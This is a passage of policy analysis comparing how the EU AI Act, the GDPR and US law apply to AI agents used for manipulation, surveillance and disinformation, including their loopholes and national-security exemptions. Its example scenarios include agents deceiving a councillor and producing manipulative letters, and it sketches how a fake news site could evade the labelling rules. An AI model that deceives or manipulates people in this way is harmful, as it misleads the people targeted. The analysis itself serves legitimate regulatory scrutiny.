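The EU's AI Act places different duties on providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them. Someone who runs a team of agents is usually a deployer. The Act doesn't count people who use AI for purely personal reasons as deployers, so a man who used agents to search for his former wife's account would not have a deployer's duties, though stalking laws could apply to him.

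| Who has the duty | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce systemic risks | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Providers of AI systems | Tell users they are dealing with AI, and mark AI-made content | In force since 2 August 2026. Older systems have had to mark content since 2 December |
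| Deployers | Label deepfakes and some AI-written text | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Providers and deployers | Avoid banned forms of manipulation and surveillance | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Anyone handling personal data within the scope of EU law | Have a legal basis, and usually tell the people concerned | In force since 2018 |
| Very large platforms | Reduce risks to elections and other public interests, and give vetted researchers data | In force since 2023, with wider researcher access since October 2025 |

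The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation is narrow. According to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, it applies only to AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, that materially distort people's behaviour or aim to, and that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that there must be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. A separate ban covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, according to Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025).

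The quarry firm's letter about road accidents, aimed at a grieving councillor, would probably fall outside both bans. Grief isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities, and a regulator would struggle to prove that one vote caused significant harm. The Act also bans indiscriminate scraping of faces to build recognition databases, but it has no equivalent ban on collecting people's posts.

The labelling duty has a gap as well. Deployers must label AI-written text on matters of public interest only if it had no human review or editorial control, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The Act also requires a person or organisation to take editorial responsibility for unlabelled text. A fake news site could try to meet these conditions by having an employee approve each article and naming a front company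 as publisher. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026), but these will do little to deter a foreign intelligence service that nobody can identify. In *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, Kovalchuk (2026) argues that these rules alone can't address the wider threats to European democracies.

The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models treats harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that need particular attention. Companies that sign it must write scenarios of how each risk could arise, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Surveillance isn't one of the four, although signatories must also consider risks to fundamental rights. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only models that pose systemic risk, according to the Future of Life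 Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter is very unlikely to cover a small open-weight model that runs on one graphics card.

The law can still influence an open-weight model before its developer releases it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a July 2026 amendment, bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. It covers systems built for that purpose and those that foreseeably and repeatably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for manipulation, but it would be much harder to apply because a manipulative letter can look exactly like an honest one.

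Data-protection law probably covers more surveillance than the AI Act does. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to public posts as well as private records, and gives extra protection to information about politics, religion and health. A company that compiled secret files on councillors' beliefs and family troubles would struggle to find a lawful basis for doing so. The GDPR is harder to enforce against companies abroad. The Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American face-search company, €30.5 million in 2024, but Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable.

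### What US law requires

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so protection depends heavily on the state and the type of data. California has had a law on bots in force since 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. The law applies to the bot's operator and expressly places no duty on platforms. It would not cover an agent that deceives a councillor about a planning vote, or an account whose posts an employee approves one by one.

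The First Amendment limits what lawmakers can prohibit because it protects much false political speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content on those grounds. This protection makes it harder to punish operators for what they publish, but it also protects critics from officials who want to decide what is true. Rules against impersonation, fake engagement and the sale of sensitive data largely avoid this problem because they don't depend on a political claim being false.

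### Exemptions for security services

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). This exception also covers the Act's bans (DLA Piper, 2025), so an EU intelligence service could use a system that the Act would otherwise prohibit. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that other laws may limit the exception, and that the difficulty of separating national security from public security creates legal uncertainty.

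The EU AI Act covers ordinary police work, but some of the relevant rules don't apply yet. The requirements for high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics and migration will start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Statewatch's *Cop out security exemptions in the Artificial Intelligence Act* lists uses of AI that studies for EU institutions have identified, including monitoring how well individual migrants integrate, though Statewatch knew of no current use of AI for this.

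Governments can reasonably argue that they can't publish how they track spies, but a judge or an independent inspector with security clearance could still examine a log of whom an agency's AI agents searched for and why. The inspector would need the power to stop a search, because a legal requirement alone may not be enough, as Mali's interception system shows.
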